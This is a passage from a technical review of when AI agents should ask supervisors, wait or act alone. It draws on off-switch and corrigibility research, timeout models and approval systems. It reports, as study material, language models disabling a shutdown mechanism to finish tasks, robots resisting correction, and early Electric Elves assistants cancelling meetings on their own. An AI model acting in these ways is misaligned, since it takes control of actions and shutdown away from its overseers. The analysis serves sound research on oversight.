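If 60 percent of past runs succeeded, the odds of success start at 1.5. A signal twice as common in successful runs as in failed ones doubles the odds to 3, so p = 0.75. If the signal is instead twice as common in failed runs, it halves the odds from 1.5 to 0.75, so p is about 0.43. The formula assumes that signals are independent of each other among runs with the same outcome. Neighbouring tokens are usually related, so the method counts some evidence more than once and produces overconfident estimates.

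The running estimate then needs a threshold. If n steps remain and each costs k, the small model can hand over now or pay nk to finish alone. Handing over is cheaper when:

p < h − c/L + nk/L

When no steps remain (n = 0), this threshold equals the one from the previous section with no delay. It is higher earlier in the task because an agent that finishes alone still incurs a penalty for each remaining step. Shaikh simulated 40-step tasks with h = 0.9, where handing over was penalized 15 percent as much as a mistake and each step 0.2 percent as much. The threshold fell from 0.828 at the first step to 0.75 at the last.

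This rule worked badly. The small model's initial chance of success was 0.60, well below 0.828, so it handed over 62 percent of the tasks after a single token. The formula compares handing over now with finishing alone. It leaves out the option of taking one more step before deciding, which takes little compute and may show whether the run is going well.

Shaikh finds the best thresholds by working backwards from the last step. At each earlier step, Shaikh compares the penalty for handing over with the penalty for one more step plus the expected penalty of the best decision afterwards. In the simulation, the threshold rose only from 0.02 to 0.08 over most of the task, then jumped to 0.75 at the last step, when no more evidence could arrive. With these thresholds, the small model handed over 40 percent of tasks instead of 68 percent, and the share of correct answers rose from 93.4 to 96.0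 percent. When Shaikh made the penalty for each step ten times as large, the threshold started near 1, fell to about 0.2 and then rose again. The threshold can move in either direction because large step penalties favour handing over early, while informative steps favour waiting.

Waiting for evidence is safe in this model because the text has no effect until it is finished, but an agent working on a server may delete something while it gathers evidence. Lin and colleagues note that handing over is most valuable before an irreversible action, because afterwards there may be nothing left to save. Low early thresholds therefore suit an agent better while it is planning a deletion than while it is carrying one out.

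Shaikh also tested the idea on 257 programming tasks. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 62.3 percent of the tasks alone, could hand over to one with 7 billion, which solved 80.9 percent alone. The test used a fixed threshold of 0.5 rather than the changing one. The small model handed over 37 percent of tasks, on average 29 percent of the way through its answer, and the pair solved 74.7 percent. A system that let the small model finish before deciding whether to hand over generated over 40 percent more tokens to reach about the same accuracy. These totals count tokens from both models equally, although the larger model needs more compute for each token, so they understate the compute needed for handing over.

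The running estimate's AUROC rose from 0.51, little better than guessing, to 0.76 as the answer grew. The estimate was therefore least informative early on, when handing over would save the most work. The larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small model got wrong, so even a perfect estimate of the small model's failures would have led to many useless requests to the larger model.

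### Estimating whether help would make a difference

In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) present a method that directly estimates, for each case, the probability that support would materially improve the agent's answer. The agent asks for help but still gives the final answer itself rather than handing over the decision.

They want the agent to ask for support as rarely as possible while limiting missed support, which they measure as a share of all the cases where support would have helped. They prove that the best policy is to ask whenever the probability that support will help is above some threshold. Nobody finds out whether support would have helped unless the agent asks for it, so their algorithm asks in every case above the threshold and in a random share of those below it, often 10 percent. The threshold falls when support turns out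 to help in a case below it, and rises slightly when support helps in a case above it. The algorithm also uses this feedback to improve its predictions.

Kiyani and colleagues tested three language models on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and mathematics. Help came from recorded data, database queries and a stronger model, so the results don't account for human delays or mistakes. The models were poor at judging for themselves when to ask for help. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked on 65 percent of the mathematics problems, although help improved its answer on only 4 percent, and it still failed to ask on 14 percent of those. Qwen2.5-7B asked for help on 23 percent of the medical cases and failed to ask on 71 percent of those where help would have improved its answer.

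The researchers then set their algorithm to miss helpful support as often as each model had by itself, and compared how often each asked for support. When the algorithm learned its predictions from the text of the task, it asked less often than the model in all 12 combinations of model and task. When it used the model's raw confidence instead, it was unreliable and sometimes asked more often. On mathematics and table questions, Gemini's confidence was about the same whether or not support would help.

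The method guarantees that the missed-support rate stays below the chosen limit plus a margin that shrinks as cases accumulate. This guarantee makes no assumption about how the cases arise. With the researchers' typical settings and 95 percent certainty, the margin is about 69 percentage points after 1,000 cases where support would have helped, and about 6 points after 100,000. In their experiments, the measured rates settled near the target much sooner than this worst-case margin implies.

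The guarantee also gives every case equal weight, however much harm the mistake would do. Missing a chance to prevent a $50 mistake counts the same as missing a chance to save the only copy of the customer records. A company could run the algorithm separately for minor and serious mistakes, but the serious group might never contain enough cases for the guarantee to be of much use.

### Confident errors and unfamiliar conditions

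A meta-controller can't catch a mistake if the agent's signals look the same as when it is right, and changing the threshold doesn't help. Shaikh simulated this by giving some failing runs the signals of successful ones. When this happened in 30 percent of failing runs, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 percent, and the share of tasks the model handed over fell from 47 to 37 percent, even though it needed more help.

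Shaikh found a milder version of this in the programming test. From roughly a quarter to just over half of the way through each answer, the entropy of failing answers was no higher than that of successful ones, and briefly it was lower. Some wrong programs were generated with high confidence, while some correct solutions to hard problems looked uncertain. Accumulating evidence over the whole answer helped because the estimate still included the earlier evidence.

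Better evidence often has to come from outside the model. If the agent wrongly believes that nothing reads the log files, it may repeat the mistake with the same confidence when asked again how sure it is. A record of which programs opened the files in the past month could correct it. Shaikh suggests checking whether a different model agrees, which helps if the two models don't share the error. Outside evidence can also mislead. If a monitoring tool returns last month's list of backup jobs, the agent may reason correctly from it and still delete files that a new job needs.

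Trained predictors can also fail when conditions change. Suppose a predictor was trained on a year of disk repairs during which the backup server never used the old logs. If the company then changes its backup software, the agent's behaviour and token probabilities may look exactly as before, so the predictor will output the same 0.99 even though the facts that made the deletions safe have changed. Replacing the model can have a similar effect. Lin and colleagues warn that a predictor fitted to a large model may overestimate how often a smaller one trained to imitate it is right, because the smaller model gets into situations that only the larger one could handle. Only a comparison with actual outcomes, as in an audit, can show that an estimator has stopped working.

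### Conformal methods

Conformal methods produce a set of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. Suppose the company knows the right action for 99 past repairs, and for each repair the agent gave a probability to every option: delete the logs, compress them, move them or leave them alone. For each repair, the method calculates 1 minus the probability the agent gave to the right action. It then sorts these scores and, for a 95 percent guarantee, takes the 95th smallest as the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.9, a new repair's set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.1.

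If the agent now gives 0.97 to deleting and 0.02 to compressing, only deletion remains in the set and the agent can act. If it gives 0.80 and 0.15, both remain and it asks. Kiyani and colleagues describe KnowNo, a method that applies this rule to the possible meanings of an instruction and has a robot ask for help whenever more than one remains.

The right action will be in the set at least 95 percent of the time, even if the agent's probabilities are badly calibrated. Poor probabilities make the sets larger, so the agent asks more often. The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that reordering them all would not change how likely the data are. A new repair of the same kind may meet this condition, but it probably won't if the backup software has changed.

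The 95 percent guarantee covers all repairs as a group, so it may not hold for just the repairs where the agent acts. Suppose the agent acts in 60 repairs out of 100 because the set contains a single option, and all five sets that leave out the right action are among those 60. The agent is then wrong in more than 8 percent of the cases where it acts, while a threshold of 0.98 allows 2 percent. The guarantee also doesn't take L or c into account, so it isn't enough to determine whether a request is worth the engineer's time.

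Long tasks weaken the guarantee further. Each step depends on what the agent did before, so the steps are not exchangeable. Even if every step had a valid guarantee with a 1 percent chance of missing the right action, the chance of at least one miss in 20 steps could be as high as 20 percent. At 5 percent per step, it could reach 100 percent. Lin and colleagues describe newer methods that build sets with one guarantee for all stages of a process. Kiyani and colleagues avoid the need for exchangeability by adjusting their threshold as cases arrive, but they control only the average over the whole sequence, so the average for a year could be good despite a week of missed requests after the software change.

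## When the agent is unsure what its supervisors want

An agent can know what an action would do and still not know whether its supervisor wants it done. Suppose the disk that is filling up also holds a folder of old performance reports. The agent has confirmed that no program reads them, so it knows what deleting them would do. But it doesn't know whether the engineers would rather free the space or keep the reports. Unlike with the log files, the right choice depends on what the engineers want.

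### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this problem as a game between a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but only she knows how much the proposed action is worth to her. The robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. Acting at once includes any way of avoiding her oversight, such as disabling the off switch, so any reason the robot has to defer is also a reason to leave the switch working.

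Acting is worth E[u], the average of u over everything the robot thinks possible, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a rational human, she allows the action when u is positive and stops it when u is negative. She therefore gets u or 0, whichever is larger. For every possible u, that is at least as good as acting and at least as good as switching off, so the same is true on average:

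E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

As long as asking the human takes no time or resources, deferring is never worse than deciding alone. It is strictly better if the robot thinks u, the action's value to the human, could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the value of information, since information that takes no time or resources to get can't make a good decision-maker worse off on average.

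When the robot expects the action to be good, the gain from deferring equals the harm that the human prevents, which is the probability that u is negative times the average loss when it is. For a normally distributed u with mean μ and standard deviation σ, deferring is worth:

μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. Suppose, again with invented figures, that deleting the reports is worth $10 to the company on average, with a standard deviation of $40. Deferring is then worth $21.45 and acting is worth $10. There is a 40 percent chance that the engineers want to keep the reports, in which case deleting them would cost $28.54 on average. If the standard deviation is $5 instead, that chance falls to about 2 percent and the average loss to $1.87, so deferring is worth $10.04, only 4 cents more than acting.

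These figures leave out the engineer's time. When the $20 attention cost is included, even the more uncertain agent should delete the reports without asking, because the expected value of automation is $10 − $21.45 + $20 = $8.55. If the mean and standard deviation were ten times as large, at $100 and $400, the agent should ask, because her veto would save about $115, more than the $20 cost of her attention.

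### Supervisors who make mistakes

Suppose the engineer picks the wrong option at random with probability e. Deferring, with her time free again, is then worth:

(1 − e) × E[max(u, 0)] + e × E[min(u, 0)]

With a standard deviation of $40, the expected value of deferring is $21.45 − $32.91e, where e is the engineer's error rate. This exceeds the $10 the agent expects from acting without asking until e reaches about 35 percent. With a standard deviation of $5, the agent is more confident, and deferring stops being worthwhile at an error rate of about 0.4 percent, so it should act without deferring even to an engineer who is right 99 percent of the time. An agent that is certain of u gains nothing by deferring, and it loses value if the human ever makes mistakes.

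Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an agent sometimes shouldn't let a human switch it off. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge its driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

They model a more realistic supervisor, who makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. She allows an action worth u to the company with probability 1/(1 + exp(−u/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is $10, she allows a deletion that costs the company $10 about 27 percent of the time, but one that costs $50 less than 1 percent of the time. Deferring to her is worth about $20.10 when the standard deviation of the agent's estimate is $40, but only about $7.70 when it is $5, so only the less certain agent should still ask her.

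The effect of an engineer's systematic mistakes depends on their direction. If the agent would otherwise act, she changes the outcome only by refusing. If she approves everything, asking her wastes time but the company ends up with the same deletions. Refusing too often can do more harm. Suppose she approves only deletions worth at least $30. With a standard deviation of $40, deferring to her is still worth about $17, because she stops many harmful deletions along with some useful ones. But with a standard deviation of $5, she refuses nearly everything and the company loses almost all of the $10.

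Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a designer can strengthen a robot's incentive to defer by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but that this lowers the value of the robot's work. The loss is greater when the robot has many actions to choose from, because a robot that ignores what it knows about the human will often propose the wrong one.

### When the agent's model of the supervisor is wrong

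An agent can also be too certain, in which case it loses its incentive to ask without noticing. If the evidence supports a standard deviation of $40 but the agent uses $5, it values the engineer's veto at 4 cents instead of $11.45. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume in their proof that the robot's beliefs are correct, and much of the later argument is about what happens when they aren't.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order from a human at every step and may disobey it. The robot uses past orders to estimate what the human wants, then chooses the action that best fits the estimate. If its model is correct and the human sometimes gives poor orders, the best such robot does better than one that always obeys. As the robot learns, it follows fewer orders, until it follows only the good ones.

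The advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something she cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions at each step, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. An agent that considers disk space and speed but not legal duties might similarly dismiss an order to keep the reports as a mistake. Adding irrelevant features was much safer. Those robots obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed.

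Milli and colleagues also propose a test for features missing from a robot's model of human preferences. The robot picks the preferences that best explain its orders, without weighing them against prior expectations, so it should follow nearly any first order if its model is adequate. It obeys the first ten orders while checking whether it would have followed each one had that order come first. If it would often have disobeyed, its model probably lacks something, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this test helped robots with missing features and did not reduce the eventual performance of the others. But ten orders about routine clean-ups may reveal nothing about a preference that matters once a year, such as keeping records for a court.

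Even a robot that has considered the right goal may be impossible to correct in time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At a certain point, only one move suits the shape the person wants, while the other shape allows that move and one more. If the robot's prior belief in the right shape is b, and it assumes she picks at random among the moves that suit her goal, its belief after seeing her move is:

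b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b)

If b is below one third, the result is below one half, so the robot finishes the wrong shape whatever she does. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, because her move is also a perfectly rational way to build the other shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot treat the person's move as a deliberate signal. If she had wanted the other shape, she could have chosen the move that suits only that shape, so choosing the shared move is evidence that she didn't want it. They prove that this lets the robot identify the person's goal in one step when actions can be matched to goals without ambiguity. Critics point out that people may not intend their actions as signals. The researchers reply that the robot at least becomes more responsive to what people do. This helps when the person knows how the robot will interpret her, but an engineer who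 doesn't know could send the wrong signal by accident.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a robot that may have a programming error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general theory behind the Off-Switch Game.) A risky action is worth 2 to the human half the time and −50 the other half, while a safe action is always worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error that makes it count the −50 as +54, so it takes the risky action whatever she orders. She therefore loses 50 in 5 percent of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. Since she can never win more than 2, she loses on average however she plays.

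An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot calculates that obeying would be a mistake. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the supervisor can order the safe action and switch off any robot that starts on the risky one. She then gets 1 from each of the nine working robots in ten and 0 from the faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

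Hard-coding fails if the robot can reach its goal by a route where the switch doesn't work. Carey tries two repairs. The first, a large reward for shutting down, makes even robots that work properly shut down, so they produce nothing. The second, a reward equal to what the robot expected from continuing, works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small benefit.

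Carey argues that making the robot uncertain about more things, including its own reward function, is not enough. No practical system can reason about everything that might matter, he says, and a safeguard against some errors leaves the robot impossible to correct when it makes others. He cites the test by Milli and colleagues as an example. He would rather rely on one small, verified module than on the whole model being right, much as Foster argues for enforcing the most important limits outside the policy generator. On the database server, that module could be the permission system, as long as the agent can't change it.

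### What the 2025 results prove

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) revisits the Off-Switch Game with a robot that learns from examples. The human tells the robot which option she prefers in each of several pairs. From these answers, the robot estimates how much she values each option and how uncertain that estimate is. It then chooses whether to carry out a new proposal, leave things as they are, or let her decide.

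The supervisor is "boundedly rational", meaning she chooses sensibly within the limits of her time and judgement. In the main version, random noise affects how she values each option, so she often picks the worse of two options when their values are close, but seldom when they are far apart. The table gives the paper's results on when deferring is the robot's best choice.

| Supervisor | Robot's view of her preferences | If asking is free | If asking has a cost |
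|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Certain | Equal to the best alternative | Never |
| Rational | Uncertain | Always | If the gain covers the cost |
| Boundedly rational | Certain | Never | Never |
| Boundedly rational | Uncertain | If her judgement adds enough | If the gain covers the cost |

Uncertainty is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, for an agent to defer to a supervisor who makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value their role as supervisors not to penalise messages to the robot. That goes too far when one engineer has many requests to answer, because her answers take time whether or not they are penalised.

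Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that used only its single best estimate never deferred, while robots that used any of three methods for representing uncertainty sometimes did. The three methods differed fairly little, so a rough estimate of uncertainty was much better than none. The researchers conclude that designers shouldn't use models that give only point predictions, and mention neural networks as an example. Their proof doesn't rule out a neural network that also estimates its own uncertainty, although a robot whose estimate was much too narrow would still almost never defer.

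A supervisor may be unable to rank two options. For example, an engineer may value both free space and a complete history but have no fixed rate for trading one against the other. If the agent makes her choose, she may pick the space one day and the history another. Benavoli and colleagues prove that she then looks boundedly rational to the agent even if she is fully rational, so an agent that is certain of her preferences will never defer to her. They object to the usual way of collecting preferences for training language models because it forces people to pick one of two answers.

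Benavoli and colleagues let the supervisor answer that neither option is better. The robot then learns several separate values instead of one, and deferring to a rational supervisor is again never worse than the alternatives. Several values are harder to learn than one, however, and they expect the extra uncertainty to make the robot defer more often, which would take more of the supervisor's time.

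In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues (2025), language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. A fixed bonus for obeying a shutdown order can't reliably prevent this, because enough unfinished tasks will be worth more than the bonus. An infinite bonus would always be large enough, but then every plan that obeys the order has infinite value, and the agent can't tell a useful plan from a useless one.

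Benavoli and colleagues instead rank plans first by whether they obey the shutdown order, and only then by the value of the tasks, so no amount of useful work can outweigh disobedience. This suits a clear order such as "shut down", provided that stopping leaves everything in a safe state, but it suits vaguer rules less well. A robot that gave the same priority to never killing anyone might refuse to drive, since every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues leave implementing such a ranking in a real system to future work.

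## What waiting costs and how long to wait

The comparison of acting and handing over has so far assumed that the engineer answers at once. If she is in a meeting when the request arrives, the disk keeps filling and the database slows down for all its users. The delay cost w depends on how fast this loss grows and how long she takes to reply.

A delay-cost curve gives the total loss after t minutes of waiting. The curve is flat for a clean-up that could be done tomorrow with no harm. It rises steadily if a slow database wastes the same amount of staff time every minute, and it may jump at a deadline, such as the moment the disk is full. Each curve calls for a different wait, but the meta-controller can't determine from an "urgent" label which one applies.

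Suppose, again with invented figures, that the slow database costs the company $4 a minute and that the engineer's response times are exponentially distributed, so she is as likely to answer in the next minute after twenty minutes of silence as after one. If she takes 10 minutes on average, w is $40. Handing over then costs $80 on average: $20 for her mistakes, $20 for her time and $40 for the delay. Acting still costs $100, which is $20 more. If she takes 30 minutes on average, w is $120 and handing over costs $160, which is $60 more than acting. The two options cost the same if she takes 15 minutes on average. Her response times lengthen as she receives more requests, so the better choice can change during the day even if the repair stays the same.

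The average response time is enough for this calculation only because the loss rises at a constant rate. Suppose instead that delay costs $0.4t a minute at minute t, so the rate is 40 cents a minute after one minute and $4 a minute after ten. The total after t minutes is $0.2t². If the engineer always answered after exactly 10 minutes, the delay would cost $20. If response times were exponentially distributed with the same average, the expected cost would be $40, because the occasional 30-minute wait costs $180. The meta-controller therefore needs the whole distribution of response times, including the chance that no answer comes.

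### How Electric Elves handled silence

When Scerri and colleagues deployed Electric Elves, a set of assistants for a research group, they found that waiting for a user's reply could waste other people's time. Each user had an assistant called Friday. Before a meeting, Friday had to decide whether to confirm that its user would attend, postpone the meeting or cancel it. While Friday waited for its user to answer, the others might already be waiting in the meeting room.

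The first version of Friday learned from its user's choices. It recorded about a dozen facts about each situation, asked the user what to do, and asked whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A learning program turned the answers into two decision trees, one to choose the action and one to choose who decides. If the second tree gave the decision to the user, Friday waited for an answer with no time limit. Colleagues gathered for meetings and wasted their time because no answer arrived.

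The designers then added a timeout, so that Friday made the decision itself after five minutes without an answer. This helped, but serious failures occurred once the system ran around the clock. After timing out, one assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was correctly applying a rule it had learned, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

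The researchers' estimates of response times help explain why one fixed timeout worked so badly. Users took about five minutes on average to answer a message on their office computer, an hour on a handheld device, and two days to decide whether to give a presentation. If response times are exponentially distributed, a five-minute timeout expires before the user answers in 37 percent of office requests and 92 percent of handheld ones. For presentations, the assistant was almost certain to decide by itself.

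### Waiting for a limited time

To replace these rules, Scerri and colleagues modelled how long an agent should wait. Their model uses the quality of each decision-maker's choices, Q(t), the probability density of an answer at time t, P(t), and the accumulated loss from delay, W(t). It also includes holding actions, which give more time for the decision. Quality reflects both the chance of a mistake and the harm it would do, and it can change as new information arrives.

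If the agent acts at once, the expected utility is:

Q_agent(0) − W(0)

If it hands over the decision and waits for as long as it takes, the expected utility is:

∫₀^∞ P(t) [Q_human(t) − W(t)] dt

With a timed fallback, the agent waits until time T and then decides by itself:

∫₀^T P(t) [Q_human(t) − W(t)] dt + (probability of no answer by T) × [Q_agent(T) − W(T)]

For the filling disk, Q_agent is −$100 and Q_human is −$40, which includes the $20 attention cost. This assumes the company pays the $20 only if an answer comes, because the engineer spends no time on a request she never opens. An answer is therefore worth $60 more than letting the agent decide, before counting the cost of the delay.

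The agent should keep waiting as long as the next minute is worth more than it costs. If the engineer takes 10 minutes to respond on average, she has roughly a one in ten chance of answering in the next minute, so waiting that minute is worth about $6. If each minute of waiting costs $4, the agent should keep waiting however long she has been silent. If she takes 30 minutes on average, the next minute is worth only about $2, so the agent should not wait at all.

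With constant rates, a timeout therefore never helps, and the agent should either wait indefinitely or act at once. The gain from waiting up to T minutes, for an average response time of m minutes and a delay cost of k dollars a minute, is:

(1 − e^(−T/m)) × [(h − p)L − c − km]

The bracketed term is the gain from waiting indefinitely. A timeout multiplies it by the chance that an answer comes in time, which makes it smaller whether it is positive or negative. Scerri and colleagues prove a more general version of this result and point out that it can hold even when the total cost of waiting might become very high, because the agent's expected future cost is the same at every moment.

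A timeout becomes useful when each minute of delay costs more than the last. If delay costs $0.4t a minute after t minutes, the next minute costs $6 at minute 15, so the agent should wait 15 minutes and then act. The table compares different time limits with acting immediately.

| Longest wait | $4 a minute, average response 10 minutes | $4 a minute, average response 30 minutes | $0.4t a minute, average response 10 minutes |
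|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | +$8 | −$9 | +$20 |
| 10 minutes | +$13 | −$17 | +$27 |
| 15 minutes | +$16 | −$24 | +$29 |
| 30 minutes | +$19 | −$38 | +$25 |
| No limit | +$20 | −$60 | +$20 |

When the cost of waiting accelerates, the best timeout is 15 minutes. It gains about $29, compared with $20 for waiting indefinitely, and the engineer answers within that time 78 percent of the time. Any limit between 10 and 20 minutes comes within $2 of the best result. But a five-minute limit does no better than no limit, because the agent gives up while an answer is still likely and delay is still cheap.

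These figures would change if the request itself interrupted the engineer. Scerri and colleagues' later system applied a penalty for each message when it was sent, with a larger penalty for a phone message than for a window on the user's computer. If the company loses the $20 as soon as the engineer's phone buzzes, the best wait rises to 20 minutes and the gain falls to about $25. The agent should wait longer because, once the $20 is lost, an answer is worth $80 to the company instead of $60.

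### When silence is informative

Even when waiting costs a steady $4 a minute, a timeout can help if a reply becomes less likely the longer the agent waits. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the engineer is at her desk, where she takes five minutes to answer on average. Otherwise she has left for the afternoon and won't answer. After about ten minutes without a reply, the chance that she is at her desk has fallen to one third. Another minute of waiting is then worth only the $4 it costs, so the agent should act. This timeout gains about $20 on average over acting at once. An agent that assumed a constant response rate would wait all afternoon.

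Before sending a request, an agent can therefore benefit from any evidence of where its supervisor is. Friday could check whether its user was in the office, and some users carried a device that reported their position. An agent on a server could check whether the engineer has acknowledged an earlier alert or is listed as off duty.

The agent can also work on the problem while it waits. If it finds a record of which programs opened the log files, its accuracy may rise from 0.95 to 0.985. That exceeds the 0.98 threshold that applies when the engineer answers at once, and delay only lowers the threshold. The agent should then delete the files and withdraw its request, so that the engineer doesn't spend $20 worth of time answering it.

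### Holding actions

A holding action is a small, reversible step that gives a human more time to answer. Friday could postpone a meeting, and the server agent could move some of the log files to another disk. Scerri and colleagues model such a step as having a fixed cost and moving the agent back to an earlier point on the delay-cost curve.

Suppose moving the files delays the $0.4t curve by 15 minutes, so waiting costs nothing until then. The agent can then wait 30 minutes in total before deleting anything, and the engineer answers within that time in 95 percent of cases. The expected gain over acting at once rises from $29 to $53, so moving the files is worthwhile if it costs less than about $24.

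This value depends on how quickly the engineer answers. If she takes one minute on average, moving the files is worth only 40 cents because the agent hardly needs the extra time. If she takes four hours, it is worth less than $4 because she probably won't answer in the extra 15 minutes either. In Scerri and colleagues' model, too, holding actions help most when the chance of an answer is neither very high nor very low.

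A holding action has to be safe even if the agent is wrong about the main decision. Moving the log files, like deleting them, may break the backup if the backup server looks for them in their old place. But moving them back is easier than recreating them, so the mistake does less harm. Adding temporary disk space would avoid the problem, but the company would have to pay for it.

A holding action usually does more harm each time the agent repeats it. People may not mind a meeting being postponed once, but a third postponement is much more annoying. Scerri and colleagues prove that no single number of holding actions is best for every problem. The agent needs to plan them together, because one half-hour postponement may do less harm than six of five minutes each. The assistant that postponed a meeting almost 50 times chose each postponement without accounting for the earlier ones.

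### Planning the whole sequence

Scerri and colleagues replaced Friday's learned rules with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next and the value of each outcome. A standard algorithm works backwards from the outcomes to find the best action in every situation. The model for each meeting had 2,800 situations, which differed in the user's location, the time left before the meeting, any answer received and how often the meeting had been postponed.

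The values included the benefits of holding the meeting and having the user there, minus penalties for keeping people waiting, changing the schedule and contacting the user. An infinite penalty ruled out a fourth postponement. In one plan, Friday asked its user what to do. If no answer came, it waited, then postponed the meeting by 15 minutes on its own if the user still hadn't set off.

The researchers also calculated the expected utility of simpler plans, in arbitrary units. The user participated actively in the small meetings and passively in the large ones.

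| Meeting and user's location | Act at once | Wait without limit | Wait, then act | Wait, postpone, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large, in the office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | −200 quadrillion | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The losses are enormous because the harm from delay is assumed to grow exponentially, so the ranking of the plans matters more than the figures. Waiting without limit was always the worst plan. A timed fallback was better than acting at once in three of the four cases but gained nothing in the fourth, where the meeting was large and the user was away. Postponing helped slightly in one case and was a waste in the others.

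About ten people used the new version between June and December 2000, and the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were postponed or cancelled, and the assistants usually made at least half of these changes on their own. Scerri and colleagues report that the earlier serious failures did not happen again. The remaining mistakes were mostly minor, such as handing a decision to the user a few minutes too early.

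This result is encouraging, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison in the designers' own research group, with no second group using the old rules at the same time. The researchers also say that subjective feedback made it hard to tell whether a decision was the best one. Users also adapted to the assistants, and some came to meetings a minute or two early so that Friday wouldn't decide they were late and postpone the meeting.

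Not every task needed the planner. Electric Elves also ran auctions to choose who would present at research meetings, and the costs and pattern of bids changed little from week to week. For this task, the researchers replaced the planner with three lines of code that waited for the team leader and then chose a presenter. On records of three past auctions, the short program closed the bidding within hours of when the planner had.

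The model was also tested beyond meetings, on random problems with between 3 and 25 possible decision-makers. In 70 percent of these problems, the best plan transferred control more than once. When delay did little harm, the best plan was usually to hand the decision to the most capable decision-maker and wait. When delay did a lot of harm, the best plan was usually to give that decision-maker a brief chance to answer before acting. Longer plans were more common when the harm was moderate. In all the random problems, the harm from delay grew exponentially, which favours plans with a time limit.

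### Defaults when no answer comes

A timed fallback needs a default for when time runs out. The agent can act, refuse to act or take a holding action. The best default is the one with the smallest expected loss at that moment, so it can differ from one request to the next.

In the disk case, deleting the files has an expected loss of $100. Delay costs $0.4t a minute at minute t, so by minute 15 it has already cost the company $45, and not acting would cost another $100 within about 12 minutes. The agent should therefore delete the files unless someone else is about to step in, but it should first consider a holding action if one is available.

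By contrast, the agent should not delete the apparent spare copy of the customer records without the supervisor's approval, however long it waits for a reply. Even if the agent is 99.9 percent sure that another copy exists, deleting this one has an expected loss of $50,000, while keeping it takes up some disk space.

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, argues that refusal should be the default whenever a decision requires human review. SARC (state, action space, reward and constraints) is a design for controlling AI agents while they run. It checks an agent's actions before, during and after they happen, and sends some of them to a person. In Besanson's main example, an agent needs approval for any purchase order of at least €50,000. If nobody answers within 600 seconds, the system refuses the order. If the reviewer changes the order, the system checks the new version before sending it.

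SARC also tests whether human review is fast enough. It compares the expected wait for a reviewer with the action's reversibility window, which is how long the company can undo the action without the cost growing. If the wait is longer than the window, Besanson regards review as structurally too slow. The company must then add reviewers, send requests earlier, forbid the action outright or refuse it when nobody answers in time.

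The test is useful because it turns "a human is in the loop" into something a company can measure. But many answers can be late even when the average wait fits the window. If response times are exponentially distributed with an average of 10 minutes, 37 percent of answers miss a 10-minute window. Besanson's formula also counts the wait only until a reviewer picks up the request, so it leaves out the review itself. Reviews in his simulation take six minutes on average. If their lengths are exponentially distributed, as his formula assumes, 19 percent would take more than 10 minutes even if every review started immediately. A better test would measure the share of final answers that arrive in time.

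The reversibility window is also the wrong measure when the agent waits before acting, because there is nothing yet to undo. If the agent is holding a purchase order, the acceptable wait is how long the company can do without the goods, which depends on the delay-cost curve. The window suits cases where the agent acts first and a person reviews the action afterwards. For example, an agent could move the log files at once if the engineer can have them put back before tonight's backup.

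Besanson's strongest argument for treating silence as refusal is that reviewers are most likely to miss requests when they are overloaded. If silence means approval, human review disappears when the most requests need it. A short timeout can also make review meaningless. Sending a request at 3 a.m. with a one-minute limit is almost the same as acting without asking, so the agent shouldn't be free to choose its own timeout on actions that require approval.

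Refusing by default is safe only if doing nothing is safe, so it suits a purchase order better than a disk that is filling up or a patient who is getting worse. If a company refuses urgent repairs by default, it has to provide either someone who will answer in time or a holding action that the agent may always take.

Besanson tested SARC on simulated purchasing, with 1,000 orders in each of 50 runs. About 27 large orders per run went through without the required approval when the system checked orders only afterwards, and none did when SARC checked them first. Two simpler systems that also checked large orders first did equally well on this measure, so the result supports checking before acting more than it supports SARC. The result also assumes that the checks never fail. SARC sent about 160 orders per run to a person, and the results don't include the cost of refusing sound orders when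 nobody answered.

### When control should return to the agent

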